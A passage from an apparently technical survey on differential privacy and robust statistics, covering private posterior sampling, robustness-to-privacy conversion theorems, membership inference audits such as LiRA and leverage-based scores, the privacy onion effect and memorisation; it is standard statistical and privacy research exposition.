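With s = 1, setting b = 0.886 gives ε = 1. A record at distance 5 from the mean then has about 0.000015 times the weight of a record at the centre, so this posterior also resists outliers. With 10,000 clean records and a known variance of 1, a draw from it has a typical error of 0.027, compared with 0.014 for a draw from the ordinary posterior. Under contamination with p = 0.32, the typical error would be about 0.021, but the guarantee would hold only for typical datasets.

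The formula depends on the units of measurement. If s is 0.1, M is 3.99, and no choice of b brings ε below 7.5. Measuring the same outcome in units ten times smaller makes s equal to 1 again. This improves privacy because it makes the loss smaller, so each record has less weight relative to the prior.

Jewson and colleagues tested the method against earlier private versions of logistic regression. In simulations, it estimated the coefficients with the smallest error once there were enough records, and its margin was wider at larger ε. They also trained a neural network with one layer of ten hidden units to predict a numerical outcome. DP-SGD predicted better than the method on small datasets and worse on large ones.

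However, the ε again applies only to an exact draw from the posterior, and because this loss is generally not convex, no theorem bounds how long sampling must run to come close to one. Jewson and colleagues relied on the software's warnings to judge convergence. DP-SGD protects every training step, so it does not require that judgement, and it scales better to large networks. If the model is wrong, the new loss also leads to different parameters than the likelihood does. Some statisticians prefer those parameters because outliers influence them less, but an analyst who uses them is estimating something slightly different.

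### Raising the likelihood to a power

Raising the likelihood to a power w below 1, which worked well for a coin, does not solve the problem for a normal model. Multiplying a quantity that has no limit by w leaves it without a limit, as Jewson and colleagues point out. In the example with 100 records and a unit prior, the posterior moves by

μ = w · |u − v| / √(100w + 1).

With w = 0.25, μ is 0.29 for records 6 apart but 4.9 for records 100 apart, where the best attack is right 99.3% of the time. Lowering μ to 0.6 for records 100 apart requires w = 0.008, and the 100 records together then count for less than one record.

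Raising the likelihood to a power w does work when the slope of the log-likelihood has a limit, G. In logistic regression with a normal prior, the power lowers G to wG, so μ becomes 2wGτ. With ten features between 0 and 1 and a prior variance of 1, a target of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ = 0.27, which allows w = 0.042. An older formula by Minami and co-authors, as Jewson and colleagues report it, allows only 0.016. The sharper analysis lets each record count about 2.6 times as much, but 10,000 records still count only as much as about 420 would at full weight.

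Raising the likelihood to a power also doesn't protect against outliers. It weakens every record equally, so a bad record keeps its share of the total influence. In the normal example with w = 0.25, replacing a record with one 100 away moves the centre of the posterior by 0.96, compared with 0.99 under the full likelihood. One record can still move the centre any distance, so the privacy gain comes entirely from the posterior's wider spread.

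## Turning an outlier-resistant estimator into a private one

Raising the likelihood to a power can make a posterior draw private without making it resistant to outliers. The median tolerates almost half the records being wrong, but it isn't private, because publishing the median of 101 incomes reveals the exact income of one of those people.

Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, give two reasons why robustness alone doesn't produce privacy. Privacy has to hold on every dataset, including one close to a tie, and it has to protect ordinary records as well as outliers.

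Like uniform stability, robustness does not prevent an estimator from leaking a training record. If we rounded a median to two decimals and wrote somebody's record into the digits after that, it would still resist outliers. So a robust estimator needs a further step before release.

### Testing before releasing

Dwork and Lei proposed a way to make robust estimators private in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). They start from the common intuition that a statistic describes a population only if small changes in who took part barely affect it. On typical data, a robust estimator has low local sensitivity, so a little noise would hide one record. But the data might not be typical, so their method, propose-test-release, privately checks whether they are before it releases anything.

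Suppose the data are 1,001 values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and an analyst wants the median with a total ε of 1 and δ = 0.00001. They use half of ε for the test and half for the release.

1. Propose a limit B on the local sensitivity, here 0.03.
2. Count how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded B. Here the count is 30, because an adversary has to clear 30 values out of the way to open a gap wider than 0.03 next to the median.
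3. Add Laplace noise of scale 2 to the count. If the result is above 21.6, release the median plus Laplace noise of scale B/0.5 = 0.06. Otherwise refuse to answer.

Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1, so the test is private with ε = 0.5. If either of two neighbouring datasets has local sensitivity at most B, their medians differ by at most B, and the noise added to the released median hides that difference with ε = 0.5. If both have a higher local sensitivity, both counts are 0, and the noise raises a count above 21.6 with probability 0.00001, which is δ. On the evenly spaced data, the analyst gets an answer in more than 99% of runs.

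This noise has scale 0.06, although one record can move the median by only 0.001. Chaudhuri and Hsu narrowed this gap by using smooth sensitivity. They showed that an estimator has an accurate (ε, δ)-private version if its range is bounded and its gross-error sensitivity is bounded for all distributions near the true one. Their version adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε times the smooth sensitivity, which is about 0.018 here.

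They also showed that with δ = 0, bounded gross-error sensitivity is not enough to guarantee an accurate private estimator. If the quantity to estimate can lie anywhere in a range of width w, every ε-private estimator using n records has an expected error of at least w/(4(2 + e^(εn))) on some distribution. Suppose ε = 0.1, the data spread over a width of only 2, and their median could lie anywhere in a range a million wide. With 100 records, the expected error is at least 11 on some distribution. With 200 records, the bound falls to 0.0005. To keep the error small, the number of records has to grow with the logarithm of the range.

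### Scoring answers by the records that must change

Both methods compute the robust estimate and add noise to it. The inverse sensitivity mechanism uses the estimator differently. For each possible answer θ, it asks how many records of x would have to change for the estimator f to return θ:

s(x; θ) = the smallest ρ(x, y) over all datasets y with f(y) = θ.

The estimate f(x) has score 0. The mechanism draws an answer θ at random, with probability (or density) proportional to e^(−ε·s(x; θ)/2). Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, trace this score to a 2013 application to genomic data.

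It is a case of the exponential mechanism, which takes any score q(x; θ) that is higher for better answers and changes by at most Δ when one record is replaced, and draws θ with probability proportional to e^(ε·q/(2Δ)). Here q is −s, and Δ is 1 because replacing one record changes s by at most 1. If x and y differ in one record, we can start from y, restore that record to get x, and then make the s(x; θ) changes that lead from x to θ. So s(y; θ) is at most s(x; θ) + 1, and the same holds with x and y swapped.

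Replacing one record therefore changes the weight of every answer by at most a factor e^(ε/2). The earlier argument that a posterior draw is private with ε = 2L, applied with L = ε/2, then shows that the mechanism is ε-private. A Bayesian learner needs a likelihood with a small Lipschitz constant, whereas the score −ε·s/2 has Lipschitz constant ε/2 at every θ, whatever the original estimator.

Suppose 51 of 101 yes-or-no values are zeros and 50 are ones, so the median is 0 and one replacement could make it 1. With ε = 1, the mechanism returns 0 with probability 62% and 1 with probability 38%. If 70 values are zeros, it takes 20 replacements to make the median 1, and the mechanism returns 1 about once in 22,000 runs. It never needs to withhold an answer, because its output is already close to a coin toss when the data are close to a tie.

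On the 1,001 evenly spaced values, each replacement can move the median by 0.001, so the probability falls by a factor of e^(ε/2) with each step of 0.001 away from the median. The table compares the methods, with B = 0.3 for propose-test-release at ε = 0.1.

| Method | Average error added, ε = 1 | Average error added, ε = 0.1 | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise scaled to global sensitivity | 1 | 10 | 0 |
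| Propose-test-release | 0.06 | 6 | 0.00001 |
| Laplace noise scaled to smooth sensitivity | 0.018 | 1.7 | 0.00001 |
| Inverse sensitivity mechanism | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 |

Lowering ε tenfold raises the error of the inverse sensitivity mechanism tenfold, but it raises the errors of propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity about a hundredfold. Asi and colleagues describe this as a loss of a factor of about 1/ε. The error grows faster in the last two methods because a smaller ε requires the analyst both to guard against more distant datasets and to add more noise for any given sensitivity.

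For the median, the mechanism's error is about 4/(εn) times the gross-error sensitivity. This is the right order, because Chaudhuri and Hsu's lower bound for all private estimators has the same form, though its constant is about 160 times smaller at ε = 0.1.

### The conversion theorem

Many estimators can't return every value, and some could encode a record in their last digits. Asi and colleagues therefore smooth the score by counting the changes needed to bring the estimator within α of θ, instead of exactly to θ. All answers within α of f(x) then have score 0, so the mechanism ignores information in the finer digits. The privacy proof stays the same.

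Now suppose f is robust to a share η of corruption, with error α and failure probability β, in the sense defined earlier. Suppose also that f returns a list of d numbers within a distance R of the origin. The theorem says that the smoothed mechanism is ε-private and, with probability at least 1 − 2β, has an error of at most 4α, provided that

n ≥ (2/(ηε)) · ( d·ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β) ).

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same conversion independently. The proof compares volumes:

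- The answers within α of f(x) have score 0 and fill a ball of radius α.
- All possible answers lie in a ball of radius R + α, whose volume is (R/α + 1)^d times larger.
- Answers that need K or more changes have at most e^(−Kε/2) times the weight of answers with score 0.

The probability that the mechanism returns an answer with a score of K or more is therefore at most (R/α + 1)^d · e^(−Kε/2). This bound equals β when K = (2/ε)(d·ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β)), and the condition on n ensures that K is at most ηn. So, with probability at least 1 − β, the answer lies within α of f(y) for some dataset y that differs from x in at most ηn records. Because f is robust, f(y) is within α of the truth, also with probability at least 1 − β.

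Adding the two distances gives an error of 2α, as Hopkins and colleagues state. Asi and colleagues get 4α because they measure the distance through f(x) instead of directly.

For example, let η = 0.1, ε = 1, R/α = 99 and β = 0.01. The theorem then requires 20 × (4.61 + 4.61), or 185, records in one dimension and about 1,013 in ten dimensions. In one dimension, making the range 10,000 times wider roughly doubles the number of records required, and lowering ε to 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

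The median of 185 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 satisfies the robustness condition with α = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1 with 98% probability. This bound is very cautious. The median can return any value, so the analyst doesn't need the smoothing. Without it, replacing one draw moves the median by about 0.014, and the private answer is about 0.03 from the median on average, compared with the median's standard error of 0.09.

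### Unbounded ranges and the equivalence in one dimension

Since no method with δ = 0 can avoid the range R, Asi and colleagues also give an (ε, δ) version without it. It combines the two ideas. A private test first checks that the data are far from any dataset on which the estimator is sensitive, and the mechanism then draws only from answers whose score is below a limit. The error is at most 7α if

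n ≥ (8/(ηε)) · ( d + ln(1/min(δ, β)) ).

With δ = 0.00001 and the other values as before, this takes about 1,000 records in one dimension and 1,720 in ten. The version with a range needs fewer records in one dimension for any realistic range, and in ten dimensions unless R is more than about 3,400 times α.

Hopkins and colleagues reach (ε, δ) privacy by placing a stronger requirement on the estimator. On every dataset, it must either return "reject" or be stable, so that an adversary who changes a limited share of the records can only make it reject or shift its output a little. They report that simple adaptations of standard robust estimators for means, covariances and regression meet this requirement.

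The conversion also works in the other direction, because group privacy makes every private estimator somewhat robust. Asi and colleagues combined the two directions for estimators of a single number. Under mild conditions, the smallest error that an ε-private estimator can guarantee equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error of an estimator that tolerates corruption in a share of about log(n)/(εn) of its n records. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, that is around nine records, up to another constant factor. For estimators of d numbers, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d.

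These results leave out constants, which can be large. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, Asi and colleagues start from the Tukey median, a generalisation of the median to several dimensions. They bound the error by a constant times √(d/n) + d·log(Rn/d)/(εn), which is the best possible order. But the constant in their proof is at least 168, so in ten dimensions the bound falls below 1 only with more than 280,000 records.

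### When a computer can carry it out

For the median, the scores can be computed by sorting the data and counting. For most estimators, computing the score of even one answer is hard because it is a minimum over all possible datasets, and drawing from the resulting distribution can also be hard when θ has many dimensions. Asi and colleagues set aside running time and left open whether a fast robust estimator can always be turned into a fast private one.

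Hopkins and colleagues identify conditions under which the procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The possible parameters must form a bounded convex set, and the answers with a score of at most k must form a convex set for every k. A computer must also be able to calculate scores quickly and find an answer whose score is close to the best. It can then estimate the volume of each set of answers, pick a score level at random with the right probability, and draw uniformly from the set at that level.

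The ordinary score usually fails these conditions. Hopkins and colleagues replaced it with a relaxed score that they compute by the sum-of-squares method. This method proves inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which turns a hard search into a convex optimisation problem. With this score, they built the first polynomial-time private methods that learn a d-dimensional normal distribution from close to the minimum number of records, which grows as d². They report that the best earlier fast method with δ = 0 needed about d³ records.

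Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, extended the approach to linear regression with normally distributed features. Before that, no fast method with δ = 0 existed, even one that used far too many records. Leaving out constants and logarithms, theirs needs

d²/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R√M)/ε records,

where α² is the extra prediction error, R limits the length of the coefficient vector and M limits the variance of the features in any direction. With 100 features, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first term is a million and the second is 1,000, so privacy adds almost nothing to the cost. Asi and colleagues' slow method has 10,000 in place of the million.

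Anderson and colleagues call their method optimal because a fast private method that almost never fails is automatically robust, and fast robust regression is believed to need about d² records. This reasoning covers only methods with exponentially small failure probabilities. Their comparison includes an earlier fast method with δ > 0 that would need roughly 27,000 records in this example, again without constants. That method is not robust to corrupted features, which largely explains the difference.

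### Estimating what the clean data would have given

The conversion theorem limits the private estimator's error to a multiple of α, which already includes sampling error. The theorem therefore can't show that privacy adds less error than sampling does, as privacy did for the median of 185 records.

In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measure empirical sensitivity, which is how far an estimator's output moves when an adversary changes a share η of a random sample. This is the estimator's local modulus of continuity on typical data. Changing one record shifts the median by order 1/n, but the usual robustness guarantee only limits the shift to order 1/√n.

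They prove that for normal data in d dimensions, any estimator with the best possible order of accuracy has an empirical sensitivity of at least order η + √(ηd/n). With 10,000 records, 100 dimensions and η = 0.01, this expression is 0.02, compared with 0.11 under the usual guarantee. The second term is unavoidable because it appears even when the adversary only replaces records with fresh draws from the same distribution.

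In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) give an estimator that matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. They argue that one private posterior draw is rarely enough for a Bayesian analysis, and that making many draws loses too much privacy. But if the data are normal with known variance and the prior is normal, only the posterior's centre depends on the records. An analyst who estimates that centre privately once can make any number of draws with no further privacy loss.

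To use the conversion, Chen and colleagues need a robust estimate of the centre, which is sensitive to outliers because it is a shrunken version of the ordinary mean. They can construct one because they know what clean data look like. The estimator searches for a dataset that differs from the given one in few records and is as regular as normal data. Any two such datasets share most of their records and have similar means, so the estimate is close to the mean of the original clean records.

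With 10,000 records, 100 dimensions, ε = 1 and a prior about as informative as the data, the slow version misses the posterior centre by about 0.01 and a polynomial-time version by about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sampling error is about 0.1, so privacy adds little error in either case. Chen and colleagues give evidence that no fast method can close the gap between the two versions while keeping the failure probability exponentially small in the dimension. The evidence rests on a standard heuristic about which problems are computationally hard, so it isn't a proof.

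### Where the translation loses something

An optimal robust estimator doesn't always convert into an optimal private one. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of estimating a normal mean to within α in each of its d coordinates. The number of records their general theorem requires includes the term d/(αε), which is 10,000 for d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1. A closer analysis of a specially chosen robust estimator reduces this term to d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε), or about 1,300.

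The general proof is loose here because it counts every answer in a cube around the truth as one an adversary could cause. An adversary who controls a small share of the records can push any one coordinate to the edge of the cube, but not all thousand at once. The accuracy of the private mechanism depends on the volume of the region an adversary can reach, and robustness limits only its width.

A more surprising gap appears in hypothesis testing, where the analyst only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) discuss a family of examples with three possible outcomes. In one of them, the outcomes have probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.002, 0.509 and 0.489 under the second.

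Seeing the first outcome even once shows that the second distribution is the true one, and if it is, a few thousand records will almost certainly include that outcome. An adversary who can replace a few records per thousand can erase every such outcome. The analyst then has to detect a difference of about 0.01 between the other two outcomes, which takes on the order of 10,000 records instead of 1,000. So when the corrupted share is around 0.001, increasing it by a constant factor raises the required number of records about tenfold. If the difference were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the increase would be a hundredfold. Vallinayagam and colleagues give other examples in which raising the share by far less than its own size is enough to cause such a jump.

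Private testing has no such jumps. Cutting ε by some factor raises the required number of records by at most about the same factor, because an analyst can run a less private test on a random subset of a larger dataset. If robust and private testing are equivalent, it seems strange that only one of them has these jumps.

The conversion links the corrupted share η to 1/(nε), with unspecified constants, and not to ε alone. In the example, a private test needs about 10,000 records whether ε is 0.1 or 0.01. At about that sample size, the achievable ε therefore drops tenfold with almost no extra data, and the tolerable share 1/(nε) rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The range of ε over which the private requirement barely changes corresponds to the jump in the robust requirement.

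The theorem remains true, but sample sizes predicted from it can be badly wrong. It leaves open a constant factor in η, which can change the number of records a robust test needs from 1,000 to 10,000. The jumps also mean that no general method can make a robust test slightly more robust with only a constant factor more data, although subsampling does the equivalent for privacy.

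## Checking a trained model record by record

The guarantees so far depend on a convex loss, added noise, a robust estimator or a well-chosen prior. Most large neural networks have none of these, so nobody can say in advance how much one record could change them. After training, their developers can still estimate which records influenced the model most and check whether an adversary could tell that those records were in the training data.

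### Leverage and error in linear regression

In linear regression, we can work out exactly why the two groups of records should coincide. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, trace a record's exposure to membership inference to its leverage, which is how unusual its features are, and its distance from the true regression line.

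Suppose the record has features a and outcome v, and the other n − 1 records are a random sample. Their p features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, which describes the spread in each direction. Their outcomes are θ·a plus noise with variance σ². Two numbers describe the record we want to detect:

e = v − θ·a, its structural error

h = aᵀΣ⁻¹a, its leverage, which averages p over the population.

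Let θ₋ be the least-squares fit without the record and θ₊ the fit with it. The record's held-out error is r = v − θ₋·a, and its training error is r₊ = v − θ₊·a. The equations that define the two fits differ only in the terms for this record, so subtracting one from the other gives

G · (θ₊ − θ₋) = a · r₊, where G is the sum of aⱼaⱼᵀ over the other records.

Adding the record therefore moves its own prediction by s·r₊, where s = aᵀG⁻¹a. That movement is also r − r₊, the amount by which the error shrinks, so

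r₊ = r / (1 + s).

Training on a record always moves the fit towards it, and the shift grows with s. When the features are normally distributed, Dorseuil and colleagues show that s equals h divided by a random number with mean n − p, so s is close to h/(n − p).

The loss is the squared error. The gap between held-out and training loss is therefore r²·(1 − 1/(1 + s)²), or about 2s·r² when s is small. The held-out error r is e plus a random error with variance σ²s, which comes from estimating the line from the other records. For small s, r² therefore averages about e², and

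average gap ≈ 2 · e² · h / (n − p).

The next term in the expansion is (4e²h + h²(2σ² − 3e²))/(n − p)². The values in the table include this term and are for 1,000 records, 20 features and unit noise. An adversary who sees only the model's loss on the record does best by answering "member" when that loss is below a cut-off. The last column gives the accuracy of this attack when the record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member.

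| Leverage h | Squared error e² | Average loss gap | Best accuracy from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (average) | 1 | 0.04 | 53% |
| 80 | 1 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 20 | 9 | 0.36 | 58% |
| 80 | 9 | 1.3 | 66% |

The gap and the accuracy rise together because including the record shifts its error by about s·e, while the random variation in that error is about σ√s. The errors with and without the record are therefore about (|e|/σ)·√s standard deviations apart, which for unit noise is the square root of half the gap. A record with unusual features that lies on the line hardly moves the fit, and the adversary learns little from its loss. The most exposed records have both unusual features and a large error. With 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the gap in the last row falls to 0.14 and the accuracy to 55%.

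These accuracies are for an adversary who doesn't know the other records. As with the clipped mean, an adversary who did know them could identify the remaining record from the exact coefficients. The assumption of normal features is also optimistic. With 20 normal features, about four records in a billion would have a leverage of 80, but real data often contain records that extreme.

### Training comparison models

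A neural network has no formula for the loss it would have had without a given record, so attackers estimate it by training other networks. Reza Shokri and co-authors introduced this idea in 2017. The standard method today is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and co-authors published in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Train many comparison models in the same way as the model under attack, each on a random subset of the available records.
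2. In each one, measure how confidently the model classifies the target record.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Measure the same value in the model under attack, and answer "member" if it is more probable under the first distribution.

A developer who repeats the attack on many models gets a success rate for each record, where 50% is no better than guessing. This rate measures how much a given training procedure leaks about the record, regardless of the random seed.

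The attack takes a lot of computation. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used about 1,000 GPU-hours to train 200,000 small image classifiers so they could measure success rates precisely. Dorseuil and colleagues needed 143 GPU-hours to train 200 comparison models on a set of photographs in 100 classes. A newer attack, RMIA, compares the target with other records from the population and needs fewer models, but still at least one. For a model that took weeks to train on thousands of processors, even one or two extra runs are usually too many.

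### A score from the last layer

The last layer of most networks is a linear model whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. Dorseuil and colleagues treat those features as fixed and estimate each record's loss gap from this layer alone, with no retraining. They derive one estimate from the influence function and another from a single step of Newton's method on the data without the record. For squared loss the estimates are

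2 · r₊² · H and 2 · r₊² · H / (1 − H), where H = s/(1 + s).

H is the record's leverage within the training data and lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no classifier, the first estimate becomes H·(1 − q)/q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the record's true label. The second estimate is again the first divided by 1 − H.

For a record with leverage 80 and a held-out error of 3, the true gap is 1.31, and the estimates are 1.16 and 1.26. Both estimates are far too low for extreme records. At H = 0.9, the first is 2% of the true gap and the second is 18%. As H approaches 1, the model fits the record almost perfectly, so the training error vanishes and both estimates fall to zero, which can make a completely memorised record look safe.

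Dorseuil and colleagues tested the scores against LiRA, with 200 comparison models and 16 target models in each setting. They took the 1% of records that LiRA detected most reliably and measured what share were among the 5% with the highest scores. Random selection would give 5%. The table compares the Newton score with the simplest alternative, ranking records by training loss. The last column is the rank correlation between the Newton score and LiRA's success rate over all records.

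| Data | Model | Found by training loss | Found by Newton score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images | Linear layer on a pre-trained network | 74% | 90% | 0.60 |
| California house prices | Small neural network | 52% | 75% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small convolutional network | 54% | 63% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% | 0.69 |
| Energy use of buildings | Small neural network | 13% | 33% | 0.54 |
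| Film reviews | Small BERT, fully trained | 28% | 29% | 0.39 |
| California house prices | Linear (ridge) regression | 12% | 13% | 0.05 |
| Film reviews | Linear layer on a larger BERT | 11% | 8% | 0.04 |

They report that their scores beat the training loss in seven of the eight settings, but the margin is convincing only in the first four rows. In the next three, it is smaller than the variation between target models. The energy data contain so few records that the top 1% is about seven.

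Surprisingly, the score did poorly on linear regression, where the theory is closest to exact. This is probably because a regression with few features and thousands of records barely leaks, so LiRA's own ranking is mostly noise. The theory held up better at the very top of the ranking. The top 0.1% of records by Newton score contained 36% of the 0.1% that LiRA ranked most exposed, against 6% for the top 0.1% by training loss.

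The rank correlations show that the Newton score is useful for finding the worst cases but much less useful for ranking the other records. On CIFAR-10, the training loss has the same rank correlation with LiRA as the Newton score does. The Newton score also agrees less well with RMIA than with LiRA, especially for regression. Dorseuil and colleagues attribute this to RMIA measuring the effect of replacing a record, while their score estimates the effect of removing one.

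The Newton score failed in the setting with the most leakage. On the photographs in 100 classes, LiRA was right about an average record 83% of the time, and some of the ResNet-50 networks reached 99% training accuracy. The Newton score identified 18% of the most exposed records, while the training loss identified 22%. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that a network this close to fitting all its training data needs a different analysis, and that their approximation for its large last layer may also have made the score less accurate. The score also falls as H approaches 1, which may be part of the cause.

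Computing the score takes little time. Scoring every CIFAR-10 record took 30 seconds, and training the 200 comparison models took 13 GPU-hours. An influence calculation over the whole network took over two hours for each model and found fewer of the exposed records. A version of the score also works for records outside the training set, so a developer can check a new record before adding it. On CIFAR-10, this version found 79% of the most exposed records.

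### Which records networks expose

Other studies looked at what the exposed records have in common. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) studied a CIFAR-10 classifier that generalises well, with 91.8% accuracy on new images. A simple attack using its loss still had an advantage of 0.15. When they mapped the network's internal features in two dimensions, most of the training images that the attack detected at a 1% false positive rate lay at the edges of their class's cluster. These included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large sky. Heat maps of the pixels behind each decision often highlighted incidental details, such as the net.

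This fits the leverage theory, since an image far from its class centre has unusual features. But the evidence is mainly pictures from one network under one weak attack. Khalil and colleagues also interpret it inconsistently, suggesting that noisy images may resist the attack but later concluding that they are among those exposed to it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, ran LiRA with 20 comparison models at regular points during training. In their smallest CIFAR-10 network, a record's exposure correlated at 0.45 with its influence on the model and at about 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about it. Influential records therefore tend to be more exposed, but the relationship is far from exact. The size of a record's gradient had almost no correlation with exposure. Dorseuil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81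 for a similar quantity on CIFAR-10, so this result seems to depend on the details of the measurement.

Chen and colleagues also found that exposure develops early. By epoch 150 of 400, more than 70% of the records that would end up exposed could already be identified. They then compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The share of low-risk records that became highly exposed between one measurement and the next peaked at 2.7% in ordinary training and 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimisation, so smoothness in the parameters went with less exposure in this comparison.

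An exposed record can have a low loss in the finished model. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the records LiRA detects best have a low loss in the model that trained on them and a high loss in models that did not. The training set's loss distribution therefore lacks the high-loss records that a fresh sample would contain.

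A whole model's vulnerability to membership inference can be estimated from the share of new records whose loss exceeds a threshold that only 0.1% of training records exceed. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, a straight-line fit on this share predicted LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The typical error was 8.6 points for the difference between training and test accuracy, a common rough guide.

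The estimate doesn't work for language models, whose losses have almost the same distribution on training texts and new texts. Dodd and colleagues instead used the AUC of a simple loss attack for five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and the typical error was 1.8 points. They suggest that language models react less to a single text because large text collections repeat most of their content in slightly different words. In regression terms, a text with many near-copies has low leverage.

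### Removing the exposed records

A developer who can identify the exposed records could delete them and retrain. Carlini and colleagues tried this in 2022. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by LiRA's success rate on each, deleted the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the remaining 45,000.

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA had originally detected 1.5% of members. Among the 45,000 images kept after the outliers were deleted, it had detected only 0.1%, so that was the expected rate after retraining, but the measured rate was 0.6%. Deleting the outliers had turned some previously safe images into outliers. This is called the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another.

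They then ruled out several other explanations:

- **Noise in the ranking.** Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller training set.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the detection rate almost unchanged.
- **Duplicate images.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates.
- **Freed memory in the network.** The effect also persisted when they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 new, randomly labelled outliers, which should have used up any freed capacity.

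Linear regression shows how this can happen. The leverages H of the training records always add up to the number of features, so deleting a record with high leverage raises the combined leverage of the others by the same amount. Suppose a regression through the origin has one feature, with 98 records at 1, one at 3 and one at 10. The record at 3 has a leverage of 9/207, or 4.3%. After the record at 10 is deleted, that leverage rises to 9/107, or 8.4%. This is only an analogy for neural networks, which have no such fixed total.

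Khalil and colleagues suggest deleting exposed records and retraining, but leave open whether this creates new risks. The onion experiment had already shown that it does for CIFAR-10. Deletion still lowered the detection rate by more than half, and it protects the people whose records are removed. But the developer chooses which records to delete by looking at the data, so the procedure gives no formal guarantee to anyone else. Carlini and colleagues warn that deleting one person's record on request can make others easier to detect, and that a few deletions can make an audit out of date. Dorseuil and colleagues instead suggest using their score to choose test records for audits, or to decide which records need more protection during training.

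### Rare records that the model needs

Exposed records may also be useful. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman defined memorisation in a way close to sensitivity. A model memorises a record's label if removing the record from the training data substantially changes the probability that the model gives that label. He argued that models cannot learn some data accurately without memorisation, because the data have a long tail of many rare types of record that together make up a sizeable share.

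Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, and 20% of the population belongs to 2,000 rare types that each make up 0.01% of the population. About 37% of these types will appear exactly once in the training data, and they account for 7.4% of all future records. To classify those future records well, the learner has to rely on a single example of each type.

A smooth learner can't reliably learn a label from a single example. Suppose there are ten classes and the learner would guess the right label 10% of the time without the example. If the learner is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the example can raise this to at most about 27%. The learner also can't tell whether a lone example is a valid rare case, a labelling error or a planted record, so limiting the influence of errors and planted records also limits what it can learn from valid rare cases.

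How much this matters on average is disputed. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) notes that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found in 2020 that deleting the 0.1% of images a network was most likely to memorise left its test accuracy unchanged. In the onion experiment, deleting 10% of the images lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. But an average can hide a large loss in a small group. Hayes also cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, which found that private training raises the error most for poorly represented groups. People in these groups are also the ones an ordinary model is most likely to expose.

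Khalil and colleagues measured the average cost for several defences. The table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 classifier, along with the advantage of a simple loss attack.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.9% | 0.22 |
| Moderate penalty and dropout | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Strong penalty | 59.7% | 0.01 |
| Private training (DP-SGD), ε = 4.95 | 59.6% | 0.01 |

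Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Moderate smoothing improved both accuracy and privacy, because the undefended model had overfitted. More smoothing improved privacy further but greatly reduced accuracy. The strong penalty did as well as private training on both measures, but it has no guarantee against a better attack, and this attack measures only average leakage.

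Accuracy can fall less when the model has already learned most of what it needs from other data. The film-review experiment by Waheed and colleagues suggests this, because accuracy fell only slightly at ε = 8.

Planted records can also mislead people who run membership tests. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that planting records in a language model's training data can make the tests do much worse than random guessing, and proved that a test's accuracy trades off against its resistance to planting. This matters most to outsiders, such as a court deciding whether a company trained on a copyrighted book. Developers checking their own models already know which records they trained on, but planted records could still change how exposed each one appears.

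### Training for test-time robustness

Adversarial training aims to make a classifier robust at test time. At each step, it trains on the worst-case version of each input within a small distance. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal found that models trained this way were more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones.

This happens because adversarial training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training points, while new points often remain close to it. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, the journal version of the work by Yeom and colleagues on the membership game, describes an attack that estimates a record's distance to this boundary and classifies the record as a member when the distance is large. On a standard image dataset, the attack was correct up to 90% of the time.

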